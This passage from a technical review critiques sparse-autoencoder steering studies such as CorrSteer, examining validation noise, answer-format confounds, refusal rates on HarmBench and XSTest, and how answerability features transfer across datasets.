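$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points. On 12 prompts it is about 14 points. If the steered and unsteered models answered different sets of 50 problems, the standard error of the difference between them would be 10 points.

The steered and unsteered models answer the same problems, so a problem that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If steering fixes $f$ answers out of $n$ and breaks $b$, the gain is $(f-b)/n$, and for a feature with no real effect its standard error is about $\sqrt{f+b}/n$. With 5 answers out of 50 fixed or broken, the standard error is about 4.5 points. This is less than half the error of an unpaired comparison, but still larger than the 3.3-point gain that Cho and colleagues report on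 MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from steering all the layers together.

Suppose a feature changes 10 per cent of answers. On 50 problems, it passes the test about 59 per cent of the time if its true effect is to raise accuracy by 2 points, and about 25 per cent of the time if its true effect is to lower accuracy by 2 points. Pruning with so few problems favours useful features, but drops many of them and keeps some harmful ones.

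### How many layers survive

A feature with no real effect can also pass by luck. If it changes $m$ answers and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a break, it passes with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P(\text{tie})\big).$$

A useless feature's chance of surviving is 50 per cent when $m$ is odd, because a tie is impossible, 25 per cent when $m = 2$, and 38 per cent when $m = 10$. A feature that changes no answers always ties, so the rule drops it. If all 31 selected features in Llama were useless but each changed at least one answer, about 8 to 16 would survive.

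Cho and colleagues report that 24 of 31 features survived pruning for MMLU and only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. On BBQ, 14 survived for ambiguous questions and 17 for questions whose text settles the answer. They interpret the variation as a sign that tasks engage the model's features differently. The MMLU count is higher than luck would produce if the tests were independent and each feature had an even chance of surviving. Under those assumptions, 24 or more would survive about once in 600 attempts. The tests aren't independent, though, because all the features are tested on the same questions. If the model is nearly undecided on a few of them, many features could tip it towards the right answer.

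The other counts are within or below the range for useless features. The surviving features could still be useful, and on MMLU-Pro's test questions the five survivors did slightly better than all 31 features (35.1 per cent against 34.7). The 26 discarded features evidently added nothing measurable. Comparing the five with random sets of five from the same 31 would show whether validation picked better features than chance would.

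Pruning keeps the most features on HarmBench, 27 of 31, which is hard to explain. Unsteered Llama almost never refuses, so it probably refused none of the 12 validation prompts, and a feature would need to cause at least one refusal to pass. If the features acted independently, each would have to raise the refusal rate to about 16 per cent for 27 of 31 to pass. Yet the feature with the highest correlation, used alone, produced one refusal in 280 test prompts. Perhaps many features caused refusals on the same one or two validation prompts, or perhaps the program also kept features that tied with the unsteered model. Anyone implementing the rule must decide how to treat ties, and with so few prompts that decision may determine most of the result.

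Cho and colleagues suggest that pruning works particularly well on Llama because its autoencoders separate concepts less cleanly and so need more aggressive pruning. But on both kinds of BBQ question, pruning was more aggressive on Gemma, where it kept only 7 of 25 features.

### Features that work alone but not together

Pruning tests features one at a time, but the final model uses all the remaining features together. Two features may each fix the same ten questions, so using both still fixes only ten. Near-copies in neighbouring layers can add up to too strong a push, since whatever steering adds to the residual stream carries over to later layers. Pruning may also drop several features that are each too weak to change an answer but would have helped together.

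Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured such interactions using CorrSteer's own features. They took 16 features that Cho and colleagues had selected for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, each from a different layer, and kept the published coefficients. They then steered the model with 1,024 random combinations of these features and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 questions. Using half of the combinations, they fitted the model

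$$\text{accuracy}(F) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in F}\theta_i + \sum_{i<j \in F}\theta_{ij},$$

once with only the single-feature terms and once with the pairs as well, and predicted the accuracy of the other half.

The single-feature terms left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39 per cent and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the remaining 39 per cent is estimation error, because Ma and colleagues fitted the pairwise model's 137 coefficients to only 512 combinations. A standard correction for least squares would put the true unexplained share nearer 28 per cent.

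Each effect in this model is an average over many combinations of the other features, whereas pruning measures what a feature does alone. Fitting the model also sets the single-feature terms to match the combinations as closely as possible. Adding up the effects from pruning should therefore predict combinations no better, and probably worse.

Interactions were much weaker in Ma and colleagues' other experiments, which removed active features from a single layer and measured changes in the model's preference for one output. Single-feature terms typically left only 1.5 to 8 per cent of the variance unexplained in those experiments. Steering in 16 layers gives features more opportunity to affect one another. Measuring accuracy also makes interactions look larger, because steering has no visible effect until it is strong enough to change whether the answer is right.

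### Other ways to prune

Backward elimination is one way to account for interactions between features. It starts with all the features in A, removes the one whose removal raises validation accuracy most, and repeats until no removal helps. For 31 features, this takes at most 496 validation runs after the initial one, compared with 32 for CorrSteer's rule. The reverse procedure starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step. Both procedures are greedy, meaning they never reconsider an earlier choice, but they do test features in combination.

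Small validation sets also harm greedy pruning more, because it repeatedly picks the best of many noisy results. If 31 useless changes each have a standard error of 4.5 points, the best of them will appear to gain about 9 points by luck. Fitting a pairwise model, as Ma and colleagues did, uses the results from every combination tested rather than only the best ones. But with 31 features the model has 497 coefficients, and their experiment with 16 features already required 1.4 million answers. Generating that many is practical when each answer is a single letter, but much less so when each is a worked solution to a maths problem.

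He, Jin and colleagues, in *SAE-SSV*, instead choose features jointly from the start, training linear classifiers to identify a small set of relevant SAE features for steering. This accounts for features that are near-copies of each other, but it selects them for prediction, so their effect on the output would still need to be tested.

Miao and colleagues adapted CorrSteer to weight features instead of only keeping or dropping them. They removed each correlated feature from the model in turn, measured the change in accuracy and in calibration (how closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right), and based the feature's steering weight on both changes. Removing a feature measures whether the model needs it, whereas CorrSteer tests whether adding more of it helps. The adapted method still tests features one at a time. Since removing single features had negligible effects in their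 experiments, weights calculated from those effects may mostly reflect noise.

A simpler change to CorrSteer's rule would be to require a minimum gain, such as two standard errors. If a feature changes 5 answers out of 50, two standard errors is 9 points, so the feature would pass only if all five changes were fixes. A paired sign test makes the requirement precise by calculating the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many fixes among the changed answers. For five fixes and no breaks, that probability is 1 in 32, which is unconvincing when 31 features are tested. Dividing the usual 5 per cent threshold by 31 raises the requirement to at least ten fixes with no breaks, a gain of 20 points on 50 problems.

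No realistic feature would pass that test, so a stricter rule is useful only with more validation data. For a feature that changes 10 per cent of answers and truly gains 2 points, the corrected test would need about 3,600 problems to detect the gain four times in five. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and Cho and colleagues used 1,000 of them for selection, so enough remained for a validation set of 3,600. HarmBench has only about 120 prompts outside the test set. A researcher could split these into ten parts, select features on nine and validate on the tenth, then repeat until each part had been used for validation. That would give 120 validation results instead of 12, though each round might select different features.

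## CorrSteer: gains, controls and transfer between benchmarks

CorrSteer raises Gemma 2 2B's scores on most of the benchmarks that Cho and colleagues tried, but not on GSM8K, the only one that needs a long worked solution. They compared steering with the single best feature (S), the best feature in each layer (A) and the features in A that survive pruning (P). The 2025 version of the paper gives these percentages from one run of each method:

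| Benchmark | Unsteered | S | A | P | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 52.82 | 56.32 | 55.83 | 55.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.30 | 30.44 | 31.01 | 30.82 | 33.16 |
| BBQ Ambig | 59.10 | 62.38 | 62.08 | 66.65 | – |
| BBQ Disambig | 75.42 | 75.70 | 76.53 | 77.04 | – |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 46.07 | 67.50 | 51.79 | – |
| XSTest | 86.35 | 86.67 | 87.30 | 86.03 | – |
| SimpleQA | 3.63 | 3.76 | 3.80 | 3.96 | – |
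| GSM8K | 54.74 | 54.44 | 54.44 | 53.53 | 47.38 |

In BBQ Ambig, the text does not give enough information to answer the bias questions, while in BBQ Disambig it does. XSTest mixes harmful requests with safe ones that sound harmful, and the model has to refuse only the harmful ones.

The ICML version averages repeated runs. MMLU rises from 52.21 to 55.48 with A, a gain of 3.3 points instead of the 4.1 in the table, and BBQ Ambig rises from 59.46 to 66.00 with P. Neither A nor P is always better. In the table, pruning adds more than 4 points on BBQ Ambig but lowers the HarmBench score by almost 16, though the HarmBench validation set has only about 12 prompts.

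On GSM8K no selection rule helps, and the average for A is 40.34 with a standard deviation of 24.43. A spread that wide suggests that one run collapsed. If two runs scored 54.44, as in the table, and a third scored about 12, the mean would be 40.34 and the standard deviation 24.42. Cho and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to fixed steering, which cannot adapt as a solution unfolds. The number of tokens probably matters too, because steering that slightly disturbs each token does so a few hundred times in a worked solution but only once in a one-letter answer.

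Fine-tuning did even worse on GSM8K in the single run, but it made only one pass through the samples that CorrSteer used for selection. It gained 2.9 points on MMLU-Pro, four times as much as A.

The gains on Llama 3.1 8B are mostly smaller. P raises MMLU from 61.41 to 61.73, correcting 286 wrong answers but making 249 correct ones wrong. If each of these changes were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. P also raises BBQ Ambig from 83.97 to 87.10 and MMLU-Pro from 32.13 to 35.08. A raises HarmBench from 0.71 to 17.86 but lowers XSTest from 61.27 to 58.41.

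Cho and colleagues observe that steering helps most where the selected features are active on many answers. The features are active on nearly all HarmBench answers and almost no SimpleQA answers. They interpret frequent activation as a sign that the features are closely tied to the task. But the rule for setting the steering strength would produce much of this pattern even if they weren't. The strength is a feature's average activation over right answers, including those where it is zero, so a feature that reaches 10 on one right answer in a hundred and is zero on the rest gets a strength of 0.1. Steering with rare features therefore does almost nothing, whether or not they matter for the task.

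### Correlation, mutual information and Fisher information

Other steering methods select features by mutual information or Fisher information. Cho and colleagues argue that correlation takes fewer resources than either. They say mutual information requires storing many activations because it is not linear. That is true if the researcher estimates it from the full distribution of activations or sets bins from the data. But if each feature is coded only as active or inactive, a program needs just four counts per feature, one for each combination of active or inactive and right or wrong. It can update these as easily as CorrSteer's running sums.

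Fisher information measures something different. For a feature with activation $z_i$ and an output to which the model gives probability $p$, the usual score is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_i}\right)^2\right].$$

This measure is high when a small change in the feature would change the output's probability a lot. Computing it requires a backward pass through the model, and the method Cho and colleagues cite also requires a contrastive dataset, which has matched sets of examples with and without the behaviour of interest.

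Correlation has one clear advantage for steering: its sign indicates whether to add a feature or subtract it. Fisher information loses its sign through squaring, and mutual information has none, so with either score a researcher must determine the direction separately. Fisher information has the advantage of measuring a feature's influence on the output, which can be zero even when the feature correlates with right answers. But it measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas CorrSteer adds a feature's whole typical activation in up to 25 layers at once. A feature with a strong effect at small strengths may behave quite differently under such a large change.

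### Fixed and broken answers

To measure the damage that steering does, Cho and colleagues define the side effect ratio (SER). If steering turns $f$ wrong answers into right ones and $b$ right answers into wrong ones, then

$$\text{SER} = \frac{b}{f+b}.$$

Fine-tuning on MMLU fixed 1,616 answers and broke 1,108, so its ratio of broken answers to all those fixed or broken is 1,108/2,724, or 0.407. The net gain is 508 of the 14,042 answers in the test set, which matches the 3.6 points in the table.

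For A, the 2025 version gives a ratio of 0.202, but next to it are counts of 299 fixed and 264 broken, which would make the ratio 0.469 and the gain only 0.25 points. The same two counts appear in the paper's table for Llama, where they do fit, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The right counts for Gemma follow from the accuracy. A gain of 4.09 points is 574 answers, so

$$f - b = 574, \qquad \frac{b}{f+b} = 0.202,$$

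which gives about 769 fixed and 195 broken. Steering and fine-tuning therefore had similar net gains, but fine-tuning changed almost three times as many answers in one direction or the other. That is a real point in favour of steering, provided the ratio itself is correct.

The ratio always exceeds 0.5 when accuracy falls, as it does for all three rules on GSM8K (0.556 for S, 0.674 for P and 0.516 for A). Below 0.5 it can be misleading, because on some benchmarks steering can break almost no answers. On BBQ Ambig, P fixed 1,532 answers and broke none. The right option for every ambiguous question is that the text doesn't settle it, so a general push towards that option can only fix answers. On HarmBench, where every refusal counts as right, A fixed 67 answers and broke 3. A model that refused every request would have a ratio of zero there. Researchers have to test such steering on questions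 that call for the opposite response to find its side effects.

### Pooling and negative correlations

Cho and colleagues also varied the pooling rule and the sign of the correlation, again on Gemma 2 2B. "All tokens" means pooling over the prompt as well as the answer. The last two columns use negatively correlated features, first in one layer and then in every layer.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | A, maximum | A, mean | A, all tokens | Negative, one layer | Negative, every layer |
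|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 56.32 | 56.32 | 52.91 | 52.24 | 49.45 |
| MMLU-Pro, forced letter | 30.30 | 31.00 | 31.00 | 30.16 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro, free answer | 14.00 | 17.56 | – | – | 14.24 | 0.66 |
| BBQ Disambig | 75.42 | 76.53 | 76.53 | 75.00 | 75.37 | 12.15 |
| BBQ Ambig | 59.10 | 62.08 | 62.08 | 57.98 | 59.22 | 60.85 |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 67.50 | 0.00 | 47.14 | 44.64 | 47.86 |
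| XSTest | 86.35 | 87.30 | 53.65 | 86.35 | 86.35 | 86.67 |
| SimpleQA | 3.63 | 3.80 | 3.76 | 3.73 | 3.76 | 3.76 |

CorrSteer measures features where the model produces its answer. Including the prompt as well removes most of the gain on MMLU and HarmBench. For one-letter answers, a feature's maximum and mean activations are the same.

Mean pooling does badly on the safety benchmarks, with HarmBench falling from 44.64 to zero. Cho and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the important activations, but a diluted signal should leave the scores near those of the unsteered model. The XSTest percentages fit a test set of 315 prompts, so the score of 53.65 per cent would mean 169 correct answers, which also appears to be the number of safe prompts in the set. A model that never refused would get all the safe prompts right and all the harmful ones wrong, and would score zero on HarmBench. A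 model that wrote nonsense would get the same scores if the small classifier that detects refusals did not count the nonsense as a refusal. Reading a few of the outputs would show which of these happened.

Steering with negatively correlated features does almost all of its damage when applied in every layer. The MMLU-Pro score of 0.66 per cent is far below the 10 per cent or so expected from guessing among ten options, so the model must have largely stopped naming a valid option. Combining positive and negative features also did worse than using positive ones alone.

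### Better answers or valid letters

Gemma 2 2B doesn't always reply to a multiple-choice question with one of the listed letters, and an invalid reply counts as wrong. Steering can therefore raise the score by making more replies valid, even if the model gets no better at choosing the right option. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method largely resolves the problem of invalid answers on MMLU.

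The obvious check is to let the unsteered model choose only among the valid letters. Here is the MMLU score that each approach produced:

| Condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered, free answer | 52.23 |
| S | 52.82 |
| Steering without the formatting features | 55.12 |
| One-layer steering plus the decoder's constant vector | 55.38 |
| Unsteered, forced valid letter | 55.39 |
| P | 55.83 |
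| Fine-tuning | 55.85 |
| A | 56.32 |

Forcing a valid letter gives 3.2 of the 4.1 points that A gains with the same seed. The other 0.9 points may not appear in repeated runs, because A's average over several runs is 55.48, only 0.09 above the forced-letter score. The forced-letter score comes from a single run, but averaging probably wouldn't change it much, since the unsteered score is nearly the same either way (52.21 and 52.23).

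The row with the constant vector also supports format as the explanation. This vector is the same for every text, so it cannot contain information about a particular question. Adding it in one layer brought the score to 55.38, almost the same as with forced letters. Cho and colleagues suggest that it lengthens the residual stream vector and so makes the model follow the answer format more closely. Adding the vector helped only with one-letter answers, and not always, since it lowered the BBQ Ambig score from 59.10 to 54.00.

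Steering without the formatting features still gives 55.12, but this is slightly below the score with no steering when the model is forced to answer with a letter. The remaining features could therefore have produced the whole gain by making the model write valid letters more often, without improving its choice of answer. Automatic descriptions are a poor guide to which features affect format. For example, the last layer's best feature for MMLU is described as "phrases related to health-related actions and topics" and has one of the largest steering strengths in the set. The description doesn't mention format, but steering that strongly just before the output could easily change whether the model writes a letter. Testing the same reduced set with forced letters would separate the effect on format from any improvement in the answers.

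Some rough arithmetic shows how far format could explain the selection as well. Let $v$ be the share of replies that are valid letters and $c$ the share that are right. A feature that was active on every valid reply and on no invalid one would have a correlation with correctness of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-v)}{(1-c)\,v}}.$$

Forcing the model to answer with a letter raised accuracy by 3.16 points, which gives a range for $v$. If the replies that had to be forced are as accurate as the rest, about 6 per cent of free replies were invalid and $r$ is 0.26. If they are no better than guesses among four options, about 13 per cent were invalid and $r$ is 0.40. The highest correlation that Cho and colleagues list for MMLU is 0.402, for a feature in layer 19 that responds to "input fields and value assignments in a form-like structure". If they chose features from free replies, a feature that detects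 only valid formatting could have ranked near the top of their list. A feature in layer 9 that responds to the word "correct" has a correlation of only 0.136.

The format problem is worse on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Unsteered Gemma scores 14.00 when it answers freely and 30.30 when it is forced to choose a letter, so more than half of its free replies were probably invalid. Steering with A adds 3.56 points to the free score but only 0.71 to the forced one. The 0.71-point gain comes from 54 answers that steering fixed and 39 that it broke, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

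The best evidence that steering improves more than answer format comes from Llama on the same benchmark. P corrected 103 wrong answers there and broke 40 right ones, a difference far too large to be chance. If Cho and colleagues restricted Llama to valid letters as they did Gemma, better formatting can't explain this gain of about 3 points. The gain may still not reflect knowledge, because small models often favour some letters over others, and fixed steering could correct such a preference. Shuffling the order of the options and steering again would show whether the gain depends on particular letters.

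### Shuffled labels and random features

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on feature selection. They shuffled the correctness labels before selecting features as usual in one, and steered with random features in the other. Both performed far worse than the unsteered model.

This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the model would have raised its score, and the possibility that the procedure finds helpful features regardless of the labels, for example because it favours features that are active on most answers. The first possibility was worth testing because, in Tahimic and Cheng's study, removing an irrelevant direction from the weights fixed more programs than steering with the chosen feature did.

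But the controls cannot show whether steering improves format or knowledge. An invalid reply counts as wrong, so the real labels contain information about format, which shuffling destroys. A better control would keep the invalid replies marked as wrong and shuffle the labels only among the valid ones. Features selected from those labels could reflect only format. If steering with them also brought MMLU to about 55, there would be little reason to think the original features do more than improve format.

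Controls that harm the model are also quite easy to beat, since the unsteered model beats them too. How much harm a random feature does depends on the intervention. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering towards refusal that includes A among its baselines, uses a random control that sets features to zero instead of adding them. Most features are inactive at any given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so this control is bound to do little harm. It is a fair comparison for methods that suppress features but not for CorrSteer, which adds every selected direction whether or not the feature is active. A random control for CorrSteer should add random features at the same layers and strengths as the selected ones.

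### More refusals, including refusals of safe prompts

The study's largest gain is on HarmBench, where A raised Gemma's refusal rate from 44.64 to 67.50 per cent, or 64 more refusals on the 280 test prompts. The features were selected on 108 prompts. Their correlations with refusal reached 0.779, so that sample was enough to find features that clearly track refusals.

When Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused rose from 2.37 to 21.89 per cent, which fits 4 and 37 refusals among 169 prompts. This rise of 19.5 points is almost as large as the gain on HarmBench, but the two figures may come from different steering strengths, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately worded to look harmful, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process, so the rise on ordinary requests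 would probably be smaller.

The XSTest row in the main results does not show these extra refusals, because the features there come from XSTest itself. Steering with those features raised the score by 3 prompts out of 315. Cho and colleagues attribute the small gain to the same limitation as on GSM8K, that fixed steering can't respond differently to harmful and safe requests. The program does add the same vectors to both. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "*controlled* damage" to the model, which makes the method less useful in production even where it works, and the extra refusals are a good example of this damage.

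A separate experiment with GPT-2 has a related weakness. Cho and colleagues selected features that correlate with stereotypes in a labelled set of texts and steered the model away from them. A classifier's fairness score for the output rose from 0.177 to 0.616 for gender and from 0.125 to 0.732 for nationality. Steering in the opposite direction raised bias less consistently. The fairness score did not change for race and fell from 0.941 to 0.882 for LGBTQ+ topics. The classifier might rate garbled text as free of stereotypes, so a measure of fluency would make the gains easier to trust.

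### From one benchmark to another

To test transfer, Cho and colleagues selected features with rule A on one benchmark and steered Gemma with them on another. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks and one seed, with free answers on MMLU-Pro.

| Features selected on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBQ Disambig | BBQ Ambig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 52.23 | 14.00 | 75.42 | 59.10 |
| MMLU | 56.32 | 19.67 | 74.62 | 64.01 |
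| MMLU-Pro | 55.73 | 17.56 | 76.10 | 60.97 |
| BBQ Disambig | 54.74 | 16.11 | 76.53 | 60.85 |
| BBQ Ambig | 53.85 | 11.01 | 76.10 | 62.08 |

Ten of the twelve transfers raise the score. The MMLU features score higher than the target benchmark's own features in two cases, by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.9 on BBQ Ambig (64.01 against 62.08). On BBQ Ambig, however, the pruned set would be a fairer comparison, and it scored 66.65. The two transfers that fail are the MMLU features on BBQ Disambig and the BBQ Ambig features on MMLU-Pro. The latter lowered accuracy from 14.00 to 11.01.

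Cho and colleagues suggest that feature sets may transfer because some capture general patterns of reasoning, or because the benchmarks share a multiple-choice format. The MMLU set lowers the score by 0.8 points on BBQ Disambig, where the model has to work out the answer from a short text. If the features improved reasoning, they should have raised that score.

Answer format readily explains most of the successful transfers, whose gains could come entirely from more valid replies. Forcing the model to answer with a valid letter raises its MMLU score by 3.16 points, more than either BBQ feature set does (2.51 and 1.62) and nearly as much as the MMLU-Pro feature set (3.50). On MMLU-Pro, forcing a valid letter adds 16.3 points, while the best transfer adds 5.7.

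The BBQ Ambig features don't fit the format explanation well. They come from questions that also ask for a letter, so they should have helped on MMLU-Pro, but they didn't. The BBQ Disambig features raise the MMLU-Pro score to 16.11, even though they also come from questions with three options instead of ten, so the number of options can't be the reason. Perhaps the BBQ Ambig features also push the model towards answering that it can't tell, which is always right on BBQ Ambig and never right on MMLU-Pro. But they don't lower the score on BBQ Disambig, where that answer is always wrong, so this explanation is incomplete too.

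Steering strength may matter as much as what the features represent. In the last six layers, the strengths of the MMLU features add up to about 135, compared with 61 for the MMLU-Pro features. If both sets mainly encourage the model to reply with a letter, the MMLU set could score higher on MMLU-Pro simply because it steers more strongly. Doubling the strengths of the MMLU-Pro features would be an easy way to test this.

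The number of features two sets share does not explain which transfers work. In the published lists for Gemma, the MMLU set shares one of its 25 features with the MMLU-Pro set and one with the BBQ Ambig set, and it transfers well to both benchmarks. It shares three with the BBQ Disambig set but lowers the score on that benchmark. The toxicity classifiers of Gallifant and colleagues, in contrast, transferred better between languages that shared more features. Because different features can have similar directions, comparing the combined steering vectors in each layer would be more informative than counting shared features. Llama would be a more interesting model for this test because its MMLU set shares 11 of its 31 features with the MMLU-Pro set, 9 with the BBQ Disambig set and none with the BBQ Ambig set.

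Cho and colleagues also note that features described as mathematical are selected for every task, including the safety benchmarks. They connect this with the DeepSeekMath paper's finding that extra training on mathematics improves other skills. But training changes what a model can compute, while steering adds a constant vector. A feature that responds to mathematical symbols may instead favour short symbolic output, such as a single letter. If the mathematical features did strengthen reasoning, they should have helped most on GSM8K, but steering did not raise the score there, even though the selected features included several for equations and mathematical notation.

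*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the reasoning interpretation. In a small experiment, its authors steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B with each of the three features ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent, depending on the feature. They also warn that even a gain would be weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning, because simple wording changes can raise scores on such benchmarks without engaging any reasoning mechanism.

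Two additions to the transfer table would best distinguish between the readings. If the model were forced to answer with a letter in every cell, any remaining gain could not come from an increase in valid replies. Adding GSM8K as a target would test transfer to a benchmark without answer letters. Even with both additions, the table would test only whether the features still work for steering. Testing whether the MMLU features also predict which BBQ answers are right would require only their activations on BBQ, without steering.

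## Answerability features tested across five datasets

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer directly by choosing features on one dataset and using them, unchanged, to predict the labels of others. The labels were for answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information given, usually a passage in the prompt.

Answerability is a property of the question, but it is related to whether the model's reply is correct. Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions in a set. Fifty have no answer in the passage, and the model gets 40 of the others right. A perfect detector of unanswerable questions would flag 50 of the 60 wrong replies and none of the right ones. On a benchmark where every question has an answer, such as the Python problems in MBPP, the same detector would flag nothing and miss every error.

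### Five ways for an answer to be missing

Heindrich and colleagues used three existing reading datasets and built the last two in this table themselves. The examples are paraphrased from theirs.

| Dataset | Test size | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | When was John Lofting born? (The passage is about England's first beer pump.) | In what school year did a type of German school last merge with others? (The passage is about mergers that started in 2010/2011.) |
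| IDK | 484 | Where are the deaths? (Singapore has reported 16.) | Where was the arrest? (The passage mentions an arrest but no place.) |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | Is season 14 the last of *Grey's Anatomy*? (ABC has renewed it for a fifteenth.) | A yes/no question with a passage from a similar item, for example about a credit card brand |
| Equations | 2,000 | n = 53, v = 90; n / v = | n = 17, u = 38; n * t = |
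| Celebrities | 600 | How old is Gerard Butler? | How old is Tania Scott? |

Unlike in the other datasets, the prompt in the celebrity questions never contains the answer, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the person in training. The famous names belong to popular film actors, while the unknown ones are random combinations of common North American first names and surnames. A feature that responds to how common a surname is could therefore separate the two groups without reflecting what the model learned about the person.

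The model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, apparently the 9-billion-parameter version, since the layers match Gemma Scope's autoencoders for that model. Heindrich and colleagues used the widest autoencoders available, with about 131,000 features each, at layers 20 and 31. They recorded every feature's activation at the last token of each of 2,000 SQuAD prompts, half of them answerable. They ranked the features by five-fold cross-validation, fitting a one-feature classifier on four fifths of the data, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for scoring. They then fitted a final slope and intercept for each of the best features and applied them unchanged to the other datasets.

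The main results use the encoder's output before the JumpReLU threshold as each feature's value, so each feature is a linear probe with a fixed direction. The researcher can choose only from 131,000 directions, while a dense probe can fit any direction to the SQuAD data, so the dense probe should perform better on SQuAD. Using the values after the threshold left fewer useful features, because many were inactive, but it didn't change the overall pattern.

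### From near chance to better than the probes

At layer 31, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD and the dense probes about 0.9. On the other datasets, neither was consistently ahead. Several SQuAD features and the dense probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few worked on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ, although its passages and questions are much more like SQuAD's than the equations are. The workshop abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the features' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

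Results at layer 20 were generally worse. Accuracy on the equations was considerably lower there, and both the features and the probes had their worst results on the celebrity questions.

Dense probes were also unstable. Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD and got very similar directions each time, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences in direction can affect accuracy on new data, and so can the cut-off between the two classes. Suppose a feature is always close to 10 on answerable SQuAD questions and close to 6 on unanswerable ones, so the cut-off is 8. If its values on equations are close to 5 and 1, it separates them just as well, but the old cut-off labels every equation unanswerable. On balanced data, the feature then has an AUROC of 1 but an accuracy of 50 per cent.

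Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found shifts of this kind when they tested a single dense direction in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four question-answering datasets. When they kept the direction and reset only the cut-off for each new dataset, performance was on average 2.6 per cent lower than with a direction derived from that dataset. The cut-off mattered even more on SelfAware, a set of questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus. Resetting it raised the F1 score of the direction derived from SQuAD from 56.7 to 74.5 per cent. Some of the near-chance accuracies that Heindrich and colleagues report may therefore come from misplaced cut-offs rather than useless features. AUROCs would show how many, because they do not depend on a cut-off.

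### Choosing features on BoolQ instead

Heindrich and colleagues also reversed the experiment, choosing features and training probes on 2,000 BoolQ questions and testing them on the other datasets, and the results were considerably worse. They suspect this is because BoolQ's unanswerable items cover only one kind of unanswerability, since each pairs a question with the passage from a similar item. A feature can do well on these items by detecting that the question and the passage are about different things. This is less useful in SQuAD, where the unanswerable questions look plausible given the passage.

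Swapping passages can also produce wrong labels, since the new passage may happen to contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their method's errors by hand. The label was wrong in 18 of the 50 errors from Natural Questions, whose unanswerable items also come from swapped passages, but in only 8 of the 50 from SQuAD. Although these counts cover only the method's errors, they suggest that swapped passages make poor data for choosing features.

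### Good features that a SQuAD search misses

Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately and found a feature with an accuracy above 80 per cent every time. Chance can't explain this, because even on IDK, the smallest dataset with 484 questions, the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 61 per cent by luck. Even at layer 20, where features from SQuAD transferred badly, BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions had good features, but these were not the features that ranked highest on SQuAD.

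Each dataset has a good feature, but there may not be a single feature that is good on all five. The best feature for the celebrity questions may respond to famous names, and the best one for equations may respond to undefined variables, in which case neither represents answerability in general. To find out, a researcher could look up every feature's accuracy on its worst dataset and take the highest of these figures. A ​figure close to 0.8 would mean that a general feature exists and the SQuAD search missed it, while one close to 0.5 would mean that no general feature exists.

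The ranking on SQuAD is also a weak guide to transfer. At layer 31, the top three features happened to transfer better than the others, but more generally this held only for the top feature. Part of the ranking is noise. With 2,000 questions, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so features whose true accuracies differ by a point can easily swap places. A researcher may therefore, by chance, keep a feature that doesn't transfer over one that does.

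### Why more features did not help

Since the good features seem to be partly specific to each dataset, Heindrich and colleagues expected that a combination might work more widely. Testing all pairs would take 8.6 billion classifiers. Instead, they combined each of the 50 best groups of each size with each of the 500 best single features, and repeated this up to groups of five. Each step took at most 25,000 classifiers.

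Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did not beat the best single feature and sometimes did slightly worse. This is partly because the best single feature on each new dataset was identified from results on that dataset, and someone who had only SQuAD could not have known which one it was. A fairer comparison would be between the group and the single feature that did best on SQuAD.

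Still, this kind of search is unlikely to help much, because it adds a feature only if the feature reduces errors on SQuAD. A feature for undefined variables doesn't help classify questions about beer pumps, so the search wouldn't add it, however large the group. Larger groups also became more similar in direction to the dense SQuAD probes. The extra features apparently bring the classifier closer to what a dense probe learns from the same data, including any patterns specific to SQuAD.

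### Splitting, format or poor data

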